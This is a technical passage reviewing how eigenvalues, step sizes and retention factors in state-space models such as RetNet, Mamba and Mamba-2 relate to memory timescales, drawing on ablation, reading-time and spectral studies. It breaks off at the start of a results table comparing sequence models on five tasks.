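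Cao compares how well N modes can approximate power-law forgetting over a context of length T. With geometrically spaced decay rates, the error shrinks roughly as exp(−cN/log T), where c is a constant. With evenly spaced rates, it shrinks no faster than about exp(−cN/√T). For 64 modes and 2,048 tokens, N/log T is 8.4 and N/√T is 1.4, and the gap widens as the context grows. This agrees with Song's result that the number of modes must grow with the square of log(1/error). Reducing the error on a power law with no cutoff requires both adding modes and covering a longer stretch of the past, and each contributes a factor of log(1/error).

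By this standard, the Linear Recurrent Unit's ring has too many short timescales. With magnitudes between 0.9 and 0.999, about 90% of the modes have timescales under 100 steps and only 10% lie between 100 and 1,000, where geometric spacing would put about half. S4D comes closer by drawing Δ on a logarithmic scale, although the exact spacing is random. Cao's optimum doesn't apply directly to either model, because their modes differ in frequency as well as decay.

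Cao also proposes letting the timescales grow with the position t, as powers of t with exponents evenly spaced from 0 to 1. With fixed timescales, modes with timescales of thousands of tokens all behave alike early in a text, because no token is that old yet. At position √T, only half of the modes have timescales within the text so far. With five modes, the growing timescales would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens at position 16, and 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 at position 10,000. The eigenvalues of the recurrence then change from step to step. The slowest mode multiplies its state by exp(−1/t) at position t. Between positions s and t these factors multiply to about s/t, so that mode forgets as a power law, which no fixed eigenvalue can do.

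In the experiments, two-layer models learned to return the values paired with given keys in sequences of 512 tokens and were then tested on longer sequences with proportionally more pairs. RetNet is the cleanest comparison for this section because its decay factors are fixed. With a medium-sized state, Cao's method left RetNet's accuracy at the training length unchanged at 99.9%, but raised it from 63.2% to 93.9% at twice that length and from 6.0% to 54.8% at four times. Mamba-2, which already adjusts its decay to the input, gained less at those longer lengths, rising from 85.2% to 92.1% and from 41.3% to 51.6%. Gated Linear Attention, a related model, did slightly worse with the method when its state was largest. Cao also reports consistent gains on standard language benchmarks for models of 180 million to 440 million parameters. The RetNet comparison changes the spacing and the position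 scaling together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of geometric spacing. The position scaling may well account for much of the gains, since they appear only beyond the training length, where a fixed spectrum lacks modes that are slow enough.

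## Mamba: retention that changes with every token

A fixed recurrence can have short timescales, long ones or a mixture, but it applies them to every token alike. A name that matters later in the text fades at the same rate as the filler word next to it. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, measured the effect of this limitation with selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce a few marked tokens that lie at random positions among filler. A fixed kernel can retrieve tokens from a known distance, but in this task the distances change from one sequence to the next. A network of S4 layers scored 18.3%, and the same network scored 97.0% when those layers were replaced with ones whose step size, input weights and output weights depend on the current token. The replacement changes all three at once, though Gu and Dao credit most of the gain to the step size.

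### One update, step by step

A Mamba layer runs a separate small recurrence in each of its channels, typically with 16 modes per channel. Each mode has a negative number A, which is learned in training and then stays the same for every text. At token t the layer does four things:

1. It computes a step size Δₜ for each channel. A linear projection of the input plus a trained bias gives a number z, and the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(z)), turns z into a positive Δₜ.
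2. It computes an input weight Bₜ and an output weight Cₜ for each of the 16 modes, also by linear projection. All channels share these weights.
3. It multiplies each mode by its retention factor, exp(ΔₜA), and adds the new input.
4. It multiplies each mode by its output weight and sums over the modes of the channel.

The third step is the zero-order hold again, except that Δ and B now change with t:

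hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)·hₜ₋₁ + [(exp(ΔₜA) − 1)/A]·Bₜxₜ

Since A is negative and Δₜ is positive, the retention factor lies between 0 and 1, so a mode can't grow on its own. It also can't rotate because A is real, though Mamba-3 reintroduces rotation.

The same Δₜ appears in both terms, which couples forgetting to writing. To see how, write r for the retention factor and c for Bₜxₜ/|A|, the value at which the mode would settle if the current token repeated forever. The update becomes

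hₜ = r·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − r)·c

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and c, and Δₜ sets the weights.

| Δₜ | Old state kept (A = −1) | Weight on c (A = −1) | Old state kept (A = −16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% | practically nothing |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | practically nothing |

A large Δₜ replaces the old state with the new input, while a small Δₜ keeps the old state and admits little of the input. Gu and Dao prove that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of this mechanism. With A = −1, B = 1 and Δₜ = ln(1 + exp(z)), the retention factor is exp(−Δₜ) = 1/(1 + exp(z)), which is 1 minus the logistic sigmoid of z. The sigmoid of z is then the share of the state that the input replaces, as in a classical gate.

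Bₜ partly separates storing from forgetting. A token with a small Δₜ can still leave a clear trace if Bₜ is large, and a token with a large Δₜ and a Bₜ near zero erases the state while storing almost nothing. A large Δₜ is therefore firm evidence that the layer forgot something at that token, but weaker evidence that it stored the token.

Humphries and Midgley (2026) point out in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* that the released code also departs from the formula by simplifying the input term to ΔₜBₜxₜ, though it keeps the exact retention factor. The two versions agree for small steps. At Δₜ = 5, the code writes the input about five times as strongly as the exact formula when A = −1, and 80 times as strongly when A = −16. Retention is unaffected, so the timescales below hold for both versions.

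### Mamba-2: one rate per head

Dao and Gu (2024) simplified the recurrence further in *Transformers are SSMs* to make Mamba-2. They group channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels. A layer with H heads has only H values of A and H values of Δₜ, one pair per head (*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, 2024). The whole state of a head therefore shares one retention factor, so its eigenvalues at a given token are all equal.

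In the original Mamba, a token with Δₜ = 0.1 can leave 90% of one mode and 20% of another in the same channel. A Mamba-2 head keeps the same proportion of every mode, so different timescales have to come from different heads. Dao and Gu accept this slight loss of expressive power in exchange for an algorithm that runs two to eight times faster and allows states at least eight times larger. Their 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on standard language benchmarks, so a mixture of timescales within each channel is evidently not essential for language modeling, at least when a larger state makes up for it.

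### From A to a timescale

If Δ stayed constant, a mode's timescale would be 1/(Δ|A|) tokens. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.01, the retention factor is exp(ΔA) = 0.990 and the timescale is 100 tokens. The layer multiplies the state by exp(A), which is 0.37 here, only when Δₜ = 1. Using exp(A) as the retention factor at Δ = 0.01 would make the mode appear to lose most of its content at every token.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, plot exp(A) for all 48 layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2. They interpret values near 1 as modes for long-range dependencies and values near 0 as modes for local ones. Even ranking heads by exp(A) is risky, because each head also has its own step sizes. A head with A = −8 and a typical Δ of 0.001 has a timescale of 125 tokens, while a head with A = −1 and a typical Δ of 0.1 has a timescale of 10 tokens, yet the plot would rank the second head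 as the longer-range one.

Mamba's starting values imply a range of timescales. Gu and Dao set the 16 values of A in each channel to −1, −2, ..., −16. They choose each channel's bias so that Δ starts between 0.001 and 0.1 before the input contributes. The longest starting timescale is therefore 1/(0.001 × 1) = 1,000 tokens, and the shortest is 1/(0.1 × 16), or about 0.6 tokens. The longest is half of S4D's because S4D starts with a decay rate of ½ instead of 1. Mamba-2 model code hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, uses the same limits for the magnitude of A and for Δ.

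The distribution of timescales within this range depends on how Δ is drawn, and descriptions differ on this. In Gu and Dao's text, Δ is drawn uniformly between the two limits, whereas the Mamba code in lrnnx, a library of linear recurrent networks, draws log Δ uniformly. The slowest mode lasts longer than 100 tokens in about 9% of channels under the uniform draw and in half of them under the logarithmic draw.

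Training then changes both A and the projection that produces Δₜ. In the trained model, A is the same at every token and one Δₜ multiplies all 16 decay rates in a channel, so the ratios between the channel's timescales stay the same from token to token. Gu and Dao considered making A depend on the input too. They decided against it because A affects the layer only through the product ΔₜA, and they guessed that the extra freedom would make little difference.

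*TIDES* (Soydan, Bessa and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice for data with irregular timestamps. Its layer computes a separate decay rate for each mode from the input and reserves Δ for the actual time between observations. In the paper's toy task, 40 detectors light up and fade at one of three rates, and a clock setting speeds up or slows down the process. A simplified Mamba that received the clock setting as an extra input fitted the speeds it had trained on, but its fading rates drifted at other speeds, while the TIDES layer stayed accurate. Mamba's Δₜ is a gate after training, although it may have started out as a time interval in a differential equation, so a Δₜ of 0.02 doesn't mean that twice as much time has passed as at 0.01.

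### Cumulative retention

With a different retention factor at every token, powers of a single eigenvalue no longer describe forgetting. A value that the layer stored at token j has gone through one multiplication for each later token, so the share that survives at token t is

exp(Δⱼ₊₁A) × exp(Δⱼ₊₂A) × … × exp(ΔₜA) = exp(A·(Δⱼ₊₁ + … + Δₜ))

For a given mode, the cumulative retention between two tokens depends only on the sum of the step sizes between them, so each token can be thought of as advancing a clock by Δₜ. The mode falls to 1/e when the clock has advanced by 1/|A|. For A = −1, that takes 100 tokens at Δ = 0.01 or one token at Δ = 1. Dao and Gu arrange these retention values in a table with one entry for each pair of positions, and show that Mamba-2 computes a form of attention in which this table scales each pairwise score.

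Retention factors multiply from token to token, so using their arithmetic mean gives the wrong total retention. For example, a mode with A = −1 might store a value and then process 51 tokens, fifty with Δ = 0.01 and one with Δ = 5. The step sizes sum to 5.5, so the mode retains exp(−5.5), or 0.4%, of the value. The table compares three ways to summarize this stretch with a single average.

| Quantity averaged over the 51 tokens | Implied timescale (tokens) | Predicted share left |
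|---|---|---|
| Timescale at each token | 98 | 59% |
| Retention factor at each token | 34 | 22% |
| Δ at each token | 9.3 | 0.4% (exact) |

Averaging Δ works because the mean times the number of tokens equals the sum. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the retention factors. The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so it overestimates memory whenever the factors differ, and the error is largest when a few tokens reset the state. A histogram of the factors would be just as misleading here, since 98% of its entries would be 0.99.

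Even the exact average holds only for the stretch of text it covers. If the token with Δ = 5 comes first, then after the next fifty tokens the mode retains 61% of what it stored from that token, but almost nothing from earlier tokens. A single timescale for a Mamba mode is therefore an average over a text, and it does little to predict how long the mode retains any particular token.

### Eigenvalue products as gains

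*Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* puts this into a general identity. Suppose the transition matrix at every step is PΛₜP⁻¹, with the same eigenvectors P throughout and only the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues Λₜ changing. Leaving aside any direct path from input to output, the output is

yₜ = Σⱼ Cₜ P (Λₜ·Λₜ₋₁·…·Λⱼ₊₁) P⁻¹ Bⱼ xⱼ

The proof uses the same cancellation of P⁻¹P between neighboring matrices that gave the powers of A in a fixed recurrence. Mamba's matrices share eigenvectors because they are all diagonal, so P is the identity matrix. If the eigenvectors change from token to token, as in delta-rule layers, the inner matrices don't cancel and the eigenvalues of the individual matrices no longer determine the product.

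The paper calls the eigenvalue products the gains from input to output. That's accurate if one treats Bⱼ and Cₜ as given, but in Mamba both vary with the input. A fixed recurrence has one weight per mode, cb, whereas Mamba multiplies an output weight from token t by an input weight from token j, so the weight differs for every pair of tokens. A mode can retain 90% of a stored value and still contribute nothing to the output if the current token gives that mode an output weight of zero. Even in the first layer, the xⱼ in the formula combines several tokens, because Mamba mixes each position with the previous three before applying the recurrence.

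The identity splits up the output for one given text, but it doesn't predict how the output changes if someone edits that text. Changing token j also changes Δⱼ, which affects how much the model retains from every earlier token. With A = −1, replacing a token with Δ = 0.01 by one with Δ = 5 cuts every older stored value to 0.7% of what it would have been, regardless of what the new token adds.

### Three spectra of one trained model

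"The spectrum of a Mamba layer" can thus refer to the values of A, the retention factors on some text, or the eigenvalues of the whole block's Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the block's outputs with respect to its inputs, and the block includes the gate, the projections and the residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. Chae (2026), in *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, measured all three in Mamba-370M, a public model with 48 layers of 32,768 modes each. The table gives decay rates, and 1 divided by a rate is a timescale in the steps named in the middle column.

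| Spectrum | One step | Range of decay rates |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (−A for each mode) | one unit of summed Δ | about 10⁻⁵ to over 10⁴ |
| Realized (−ΔₜA for each mode and token) | one token | about 10⁻⁷ to over 10⁴ |
| Whole block (−ln of each Jacobian eigenvalue's magnitude) | one pass through the layer | about 10⁻⁷ to 10 |

The learned spectrum comes directly from the weights, so there is little to dispute in it, and it is similar across all 48 layers. If the model started from the standard values of 1 to 16, training widened the range from about one order of magnitude to nine. That is a far larger change than in the Pathfinder models, whose magnitudes barely changed.

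At the extremes of that range, selection has little effect. A mode with A = −10⁻⁵ keeps 99.995% of its content even at a token with Δ = 5, so no plausible token can erase it. A mode with A = −10⁴ keeps less than 0.01% even at Δ = 0.001, so it can only pass on the current input. Only in modes between these extremes can changing Δ switch the layer between keeping and forgetting, and Chae found most of the learned rates there.

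The realized spectrum is harder to interpret. Chae measured it in one layer on sequences of 8 to 512 tokens and found many small values of Δₜ, which push the rates down. A rate of 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a timescale of ten million tokens, but only if Δₜ stays equally small for later tokens. Chae pools the rates of all modes and tokens into one distribution, which discards the token order and the grouping by mode needed to calculate cumulative retention. As a result, one can't distinguish a mode that always fades slowly from one that usually does but resets every 50 tokens. Summing Δₜ along the text for each channel would distinguish them.

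Very long timescales are also hard to tell apart in practice. Gu and Dao trained these models on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Over that length, a mode with a timescale of 100,000 tokens keeps 98% of its content, and one with a timescale of ten million keeps 99.98%.

Chae's main claim is that, among the slow modes of the whole block, the density of decay rates is nearly flat and rises slightly as the rate approaches zero, scaling as the rate to the power −0.17. Pythia-410M, a transformer of similar size, has an exponent of around −0.1. Chae interprets this as long memory that two very different architectures share.

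The Jacobian's eigenvalues, however, are poor evidence for memory of earlier tokens. As Chae's appendix makes clear, the Jacobian is block-triangular because a later token can't influence an earlier one, so its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks. Each diagonal block describes how a token's output depends on that same token's input. The effects of earlier tokens on later ones lie below the diagonal, and one could change them without changing the eigenvalues. Chae acknowledges that these entries still matter for how information travels. But they hold the direct influence of earlier tokens, so the eigenvalues can't measure how long the layer remembers.

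The residual connection may be a simpler explanation for the slow modes. Because the Mamba block adds its output to its input, each diagonal block is the identity matrix plus a correction, and small corrections leave the eigenvalues near 1. At 512 tokens, about 30% of all eigenvalues have magnitudes between 0.951 and 0.9999. Transformers also have residual connections, which might be enough to make the two spectra similar, but Chae doesn't test this.

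The numerical match is also loose. The transformer measurements stop at 28 tokens, and at the lengths measured in both models, the exponents are further apart: −0.23 against −0.12 at 8 tokens, and −0.20 against −0.13 at 16. The Mamba exponents come from one layer of one model. The study does show that the three spectra differ greatly within one network, so a timescale from one can't be substituted for a timescale from another.

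### How much a change in Δ changes the state

Since each token sets its own Δₜ, a small change to the input alters the retention factors along the whole text. Humphries and Midgley prove that the effects don't pile up over thousands of tokens, provided one measures changes in Δ as ratios. They use "timescale" for Δ itself, but a mode's timescale in tokens is 1/(Δ|A|), so a 10% change in Δ changes that timescale by about 10%.

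Take two runs of the same mode from the same start. At every token, let their step sizes differ by at most a factor exp(ρ), let their values of c differ by at most η, and let c in the second run, like the starting state, stay between −M and M. The two states then never differ by more than

η + 2M·(exp(ρ) − 1)

at any length. If the step sizes differ by up to 10% and the values of c are the same, the bound is 0.2M, a tenth of the range from −M to M. Humphries and Midgley also construct a pair of runs whose states end up almost 0.095M apart, so the bound is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible.

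The proof uses the same coupling between forgetting and writing. When Δₜ changes by a factor of at most exp(ρ), the retention factor r changes by at most (exp(ρ) − 1)·(1 − r), where 1 − r is the share of the state that the token replaces. A token that replaces little of the state can therefore add only a little error. A token that replaces most of the state may add more, but it also removes most of the earlier error. This limit does not hold for changes of a fixed absolute size. For example, if Δₜ|A| is 0.0001 and grows by 0.01, the retention factor changes by about 100 times the share that the token would have replaced. The closest earlier bound is based on absolute changes, and it grows in proportion to the length of the text unless Δₜ has a positive minimum.

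Modest relative errors in Δₜ are therefore harmless when estimating timescales. If every Δₜ is 10% too large, the cumulative retention of a stored value is off by at most 3.5 percentage points, however long the text.

Extending the guarantee from one mode to a whole block makes it far less precise. Humphries and Midgley trained two small two-block models on a day of stock-market order data and bounded how far each block's output could move for any possible input. For sequences of 5,000 steps, their bounds were 540 to about 20,000 times tighter than bounds built on changes of a fixed size, but still 300,000 to 3 million times larger than the largest changes found by a deliberate search for bad inputs. Most of the looseness comes from assuming the worst case at every stage of the block at once. When Humphries and Midgley instead used the step sizes that a given input produced, and kept the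 changes small, their estimate came within a factor of 13 of the search result. In that setting, it hardly mattered whether they measured changes in Δ as ratios or as differences.

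## Mamba-130M: eigenvalues compared with layer removal and human reading times

A timescale calculated from A and Δₜ measures how long a layer could retain information, but not whether the model relies on that information. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) compared the inner workings of a trained Mamba with how long people spend on each word of a text, and with how well the model retrieves a number after one layer's recurrence is removed. They mostly analyzed Mamba-130M, a public model with 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. Layers 16 and 17 stood out in both comparisons and also had unusual eigenvalues. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that these layers tend to retain information over the long term.

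### Step sizes and reading times

In the differential equation behind Mamba, Δₜ is the length of the time step for token t, so it might correspond to the time a human reader spends on the word. Since Δₜ works as a gate, this would mean that people slow down at words where the layer overwrites more of its state.

For each word and layer, Yamamoto and colleagues averaged Δₜ over all the channels. If the tokenizer had split a word into several tokens, they used the largest value. They then tried to predict two sets of reading times:

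- Natural Stories has data from 181 native English speakers who read ten stories with 10,245 words in total. The readers saw one word at a time and pressed a key to get the next, with no way back.
- OneStop has eye-tracking data from 180 people who read 30 articles, which exist in an original and a simplified version (about 35,000 words together). The study uses two measures. First-pass time ends when the eyes first leave the word in either direction, while regression-path duration also includes any looking back before the reader moves on to the right.

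Linear regressions predict log reading times, averaged over readers after an adjustment for each reader's overall speed. Each regression includes the Δ of the current word and of the two words before it, because a difficult word often slows reading of the next few words. Yamamoto and colleagues fitted the regressions on nine tenths of the words, measured the error on the remaining tenth, and repeated this 50 times. They also tested whether Δ still improved the predictions when the regression included word length, word frequency, position in the sentence and story, and surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a word in its context. Surprisal from GPT-2, an older transformer, is a strong predictor of reading times.

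On Natural Stories, 20 of the 24 layers predicted reading times significantly on their own, though most only barely. Layer 17 explained 18% of the variance (R² = 0.18), layer 16 explained 14%, layer 22 explained 8%, and no other layer explained more than 4%. In Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 layers, the best layer reached an R² of 0.22, against 0.21 for GPT-2 surprisal. That difference is too small to rank the two, but it is surprising that a gate inside one layer predicts reading times as well as a language model's full prediction does.

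Much of this success may come from a gradual decline in both Δₜ and reading times, rather than from memory. In most layers, Δₜ jumps at the start of a sentence and tends to shrink as the sentence goes on. In layers 16 and 17 these effects are weaker, and Δₜ instead tends to fall over the course of the story. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that these two layers maintain information about the story as a whole. But people usually speed up during a self-paced reading experiment, and in an earlier Japanese version of the study (March 2026), a word's position in the story and sentence alone gave an R² of 0.23. A step size that drifts downward would match this speed-up even if it were unrelated to the difficulty of individual words.

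The results with control variables support this suspicion. Alone, layer 17 reduced the squared prediction error by 1.33 thousandths per word. It reduced the error by only 0.09 thousandths when added to a regression that already contained length, frequency and position, and by 0.07 when the regression also included GPT-2 surprisal. This last reduction is still statistically significant, but it is about 95% smaller than the original. These figures don't separate position from length and frequency, so they can't show how much of this decrease is due to the drift.

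Layers 16 and 17 no longer stood out on OneStop, so whether they do depends on the reading task. Layer 7 best predicted first-pass time (R² = 0.04), and layer 23 best predicted regression-path duration (R² = 0.01). Yamamoto and colleagues speculate that self-paced readers have to retrieve distant context from memory, while readers whose eyes can move freely look back at it. Another possible explanation is that readers speed up less over short articles.

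Even a perfect correlation would not determine the timescales, because multiplying every Δₜ in a layer by ten cuts the layer's timescales to a tenth without changing R². The regressions also don't use A.

### Eigenvalues near 0.5

Yamamoto and colleagues plotted the distribution of exp(A) separately, for all layers together and for layers 16 and 17. The overall distribution peaks near zero, but layers 16 and 17 have a larger share of values near 0.5. The researchers interpret this as a greater ability to retain information.

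A mode's retention factor at a token is exp(A) to the power Δₜ, which equals exp(A) only when Δₜ = 1. A mode with exp(A) = 0.5 loses half its content each time the step sizes add up to 1, so at a constant Δ its half-life is 1/Δ tokens. The table gives half-lives in tokens for this mode and two others.

| exp(A) | Δ = 1 | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 | 151 |
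| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 66 | 658 | 6,579 |

A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.5 can therefore lose half its information at each token or retain it for a hundred tokens or more. A mode with an eigenvalue near zero can also outlast one at 0.5 if its layer takes smaller steps, as with the Mamba-2 heads compared earlier.

The peak near zero is little evidence of what the model learned, because an untrained Mamba has it too. With the standard starting values of −1 to −16 for A, 14 of the 16 modes in each channel have exp(A) below 0.05, and the slowest has 0.37. Moving that slowest mode from 0.37 to 0.5 lengthens its timescale by 44%, while the standard starting values of the step size Δ span a factor of 100 across channels. A modest difference in Δ could easily cancel the advantage that layers 16 and 17 have in A.

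The plot also makes the modes that matter most for long memory hard to tell apart, because every mode with a decay rate below 0.01 falls between 0.99 and 1 on an axis of exp(A). Chae found that the layers of Mamba-370M have nearly the same learned decay rates in the middle and at the fast end, and differ most in their few slowest modes. If Mamba-130M is similar, its layers differ most where the plot is too compressed to show it.

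Some indirect evidence suggests that the step sizes in layers 16 and 17 are small. The Japanese version lists the regression coefficients, and combining them with the explained variance gives a rough estimate of how much the channel average of Δₜ varies from word to word. This variation is about 0.001 for layer 17, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for layer 22. Layer 17 may treat all words almost alike, or its step sizes may be only a few thousandths, so that even large relative changes are tiny in absolute terms. In the second case, its modes at 0.5 would have half-lives of hundreds of tokens, and Yamamoto and colleagues would be right about the long memory, though because of Δ rather than A.

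An average of Δ over channels can't settle this either. Suppose 90% of a layer's channels have Δ = 0.001 and the rest have Δ = 0.5. The average is 0.051, which for A = −1 implies a timescale of about 20 tokens, but 90% of the channels have a timescale of 1,000 tokens.

### Switching off one recurrence at a time

To test whether layers 16 and 17 carry information over long distances, Yamamoto and colleagues used passkey retrieval. The model reads a six-digit number, then many filler sentences about green grass and blue sky, and then has to repeat the number exactly. They used 1,000 inputs at each of five lengths, from about 600 to 1,000 tokens.

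Each run set one layer's input coefficient to zero at every token, so the layer's state stayed empty. The layer kept its short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, and its direct path from input to output. This makes the test more specific to the state than removing the whole layer.

Switching off layer 0, 7, 13, 16 or 17 notably reduced accuracy. The model still got about 10% of the numbers right at 800 tokens without layer 16, but it got none right even at 600 without layer 0 or layer 17. Exact matching makes these drops look steeper than the underlying loss of information. If the six digits failed independently, 10% accuracy would mean the model got each digit right 68% of the time.

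The table shows these results alongside the reading-time results on Natural Stories. The error reductions are in thousandths, and the controls are length, frequency, position and GPT-2 surprisal.

| Layer | R² alone | Error reduction alone | Error reduction after controls | Passkey accuracy with recurrence off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0% at 600 tokens |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 | notable drop |
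| 13 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | notable drop |
| 16 | 0.14 | 1.03 | 0.04 | about 10% at 800 tokens |
| 17 | 0.18 | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0% at 600 tokens |
| 22 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.04 | no notable drop |

Layers 16 and 17 both matter for the passkey and predict reading times well, which is the best evidence that they have a special role. They also lie about two thirds of the way through the network, roughly where removal experiments on factual recall, covered later, locate the transfer of facts between tokens. For the other layers, the two measures agree poorly. Layers 7 and 13 matter for the passkey but hardly predict reading times, while layer 22 predicts reading times but hardly matters for the passkey. Layer 0 predicts nothing by itself, but after the controls it contributes almost as much as layer 17.

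Passkey retrieval puts a rough constraint on the timescales. A mode with exp(A) = 0.5 keeps half of its stored value over 600 tokens only if its step sizes average below 0.0017. At an average of 0.01, it would keep 1.6%. Layer 17 could meet this requirement if its steps are as small as the regression coefficients allow. It could also store the number in a few modes with eigenvalues near 1, regardless of where most of its eigenvalues lie.

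### The problem of layer 0

The Japanese version described layers 0 and 17 as indispensable for inference over long distances. The later paper adds the caveat that the layers that matter for the passkey task may simply be essential for processing text in general. Other studies make this quite likely for layer 0.

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, bypassed layers of several Mamba models on ten benchmarks, including code generation, school-level math and questions about everyday situations. Most of the benchmarks do not especially require long memory. In Mamba-130M, layer 0 accounted for 30% of the total damage, compared with 4% if the damage were split evenly over the 24 layers. In Mamba-2.8B, its share was 7%, still more than four times an even split.

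The same pattern appears in Falcon-H1, a hybrid of attention and state-space components. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that switching off the state-space components in the first third of its layers reduced accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, from 56.8% to 25.5%, which is about chance. Switching them off in the last third reduced it only to 53.8%. Because the questions are short, a loss of long-term memory alone does not explain the drop to chance.

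Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) separated the two roles more directly in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They gave Mamba-370M short texts in which three friends go somewhere and two of them give something to the third, whom the model has to name. Setting the output of layer 0 or layer 39 to zero ruined the answer. They then fed the convolution and recurrence of every layer with data from a similar text with different names, so that no layer could carry the right names from one token to another. Next they restored the layers one by one, choosing the most helpful one each time, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was in every set of restored layers, but layer 0 was absent from 82% of them. In most cases, then, layer 0 did essential work on each token without having to carry the names forward.

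This experiment also points to a weakness in the passkey test. The later layers almost never encountered an empty state in training, so part of the damage may come from unfamiliar input. Using data from a similar text avoids most of this problem, but it preserves whatever the two texts share, so layer 0 could still move more general information between tokens. The texts were also much shorter than the passkey inputs.

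Layer removal can also miss layers that store memory. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove about half of the 48 layers, one after another, with little effect on accuracy. If several layers hold copies of the same information, removing any one of them does no harm, so a layer like 22 could store the passkey without the test detecting it.

The passkey results are therefore a poor test of whether eigenvalues identify memory layers. If someone picked memory layers by their spectrum and left out layer 0, the 0% accuracy after its removal would make that choice look wrong, although it might be correct. The reverse error is also possible, because a layer with very slow modes may have nothing to do with the passkey. Yamamoto and colleagues plot exp(A) separately only for layers 16 and 17, which they had already singled out, so their figure can't show whether layers 0, 7 and 13 share the feature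 or whether other layers have it but don't matter for the task.

A better test would let each layer update its state normally but clear that state every 50 tokens, then every 100, and so on. This would have little effect on a layer that only combines nearby words, but a layer that carries the passkey would fail until the interval covered the full distance between the passkey and the point of recall. Running the same prompt without filler would show whether the model can still copy a number at all. One could then compare the shortest interval at which each layer still works with the half-lives calculated from its A and its summed Δₜ.

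## Six sequence models on five tasks: do spectra match memory demands?

If eigenvalues measure memory, a model trained on a task that needs long memory should have slower modes than one trained on a task that rewards forgetting. Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on six models and five tasks in *Task-Level Insights from Eigenvalues across Sequence Models*, and concluded that the spectra reflect what each task demands. (A later version, retitled *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, contains the eigenvalue-product identity from the section on Mamba.) The spectra show some regularities across tasks, but much of the pattern could come from the type of model rather than the task. Three of the six models also use attention, whose eigenvalues have a different meaning.

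### Attention written as a recurrence

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Its output is a weighted average of the values so far, with more weight on earlier tokens whose keys match the current query. The layer has no obvious transition matrix, but *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) shows how to rewrite it so that it has one.

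Suppose the score of key kⱼ for query qₜ is a product of two feature vectors, φ(qₜ)·ψ(kⱼ). The weight of token j is this score divided by a normalizer ηₜ, which in ordinary softmax attention is the sum of all the scores. The output is then φ(qₜ)·hₜ, with the state

hₜ = (1/ηₜ)·Σⱼ ψ(kⱼ)vⱼ

To get from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ, undo the old normalization, add the new token and apply the new normalization:

hₜ = (ηₜ₋₁/ηₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + (1/ηₜ)·ψ(kₜ)vₜ

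All modes of an attention head therefore share one eigenvalue, the ratio of two successive normalizers. In softmax attention the score is exp(qₜ·kⱼ), and writing it as a recurrence requires feature vectors with infinitely many entries. That recurrence can't be run, but its eigenvalues are easy to compute from the scores. If all scores are equal, the normalizer is proportional to the number of tokens, and the eigenvalues are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reaching 0.99 at the 100th token.

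The study includes two other forms of attention. Linear attention has short feature vectors, so its state is finite. Norm attention, which Sieber and colleagues proposed, replaces the sum of scores with a function of the current input alone.

Unlike Mamba's retention factors, these eigenvalues don't measure forgetting. Their product between tokens j and t is ηⱼ/ηₜ. Since the recurrence stored token j with a factor of 1/ηⱼ, the ηⱼ cancels, and every stored token ends up with the same factor 1/ηₜ, regardless of its age. Sieber and colleagues point out this cancellation and note that it doesn't happen in Mamba. They suggest that the difference may help explain why Mamba beats attention on Long Range Arena. A Mamba mode with a retention factor of 0.01 at one step permanently loses 99% of its content, because no later factor exceeds 1. In attention, a later eigenvalue of 100 can fully reverse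 an eigenvalue of 0.01.

For softmax attention, the eigenvalues can change while the output stays the same. Suppose that qₜ·kⱼ increases by 5 for every key at token 100. The exponentiated scores all grow by a factor of 148, which normalization cancels, so the attention weights don't change. But if the eigenvalues were all 0.99 before, the one at token 100 falls to 0.007 and the next one rises to 147. The eigenvalues also depend on how attention is written as a recurrence. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* treats it as a linear recurrence with a single eigenvalue of 1.

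### Tasks and scores

Three of the five tasks come from Long Range Arena. ListOps has sequences of up to 2,000 tokens, IMDb (the Text task from earlier) has reviews of up to 4,000 bytes, and CIFAR-10 (sCIFAR) has images of about 1,000 pixels. In the associative recall task, the model reads 64 key-value pairs in a sequence of 512 tokens and must return the values. WikiText-103 tests next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles. Its score is perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave the model just as uncertain, so lower is better.

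| Model | CIFAR-10 | IMDb | ListOps | Associative recall | WikiText (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 89.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | under 1.5% | 74.3 |
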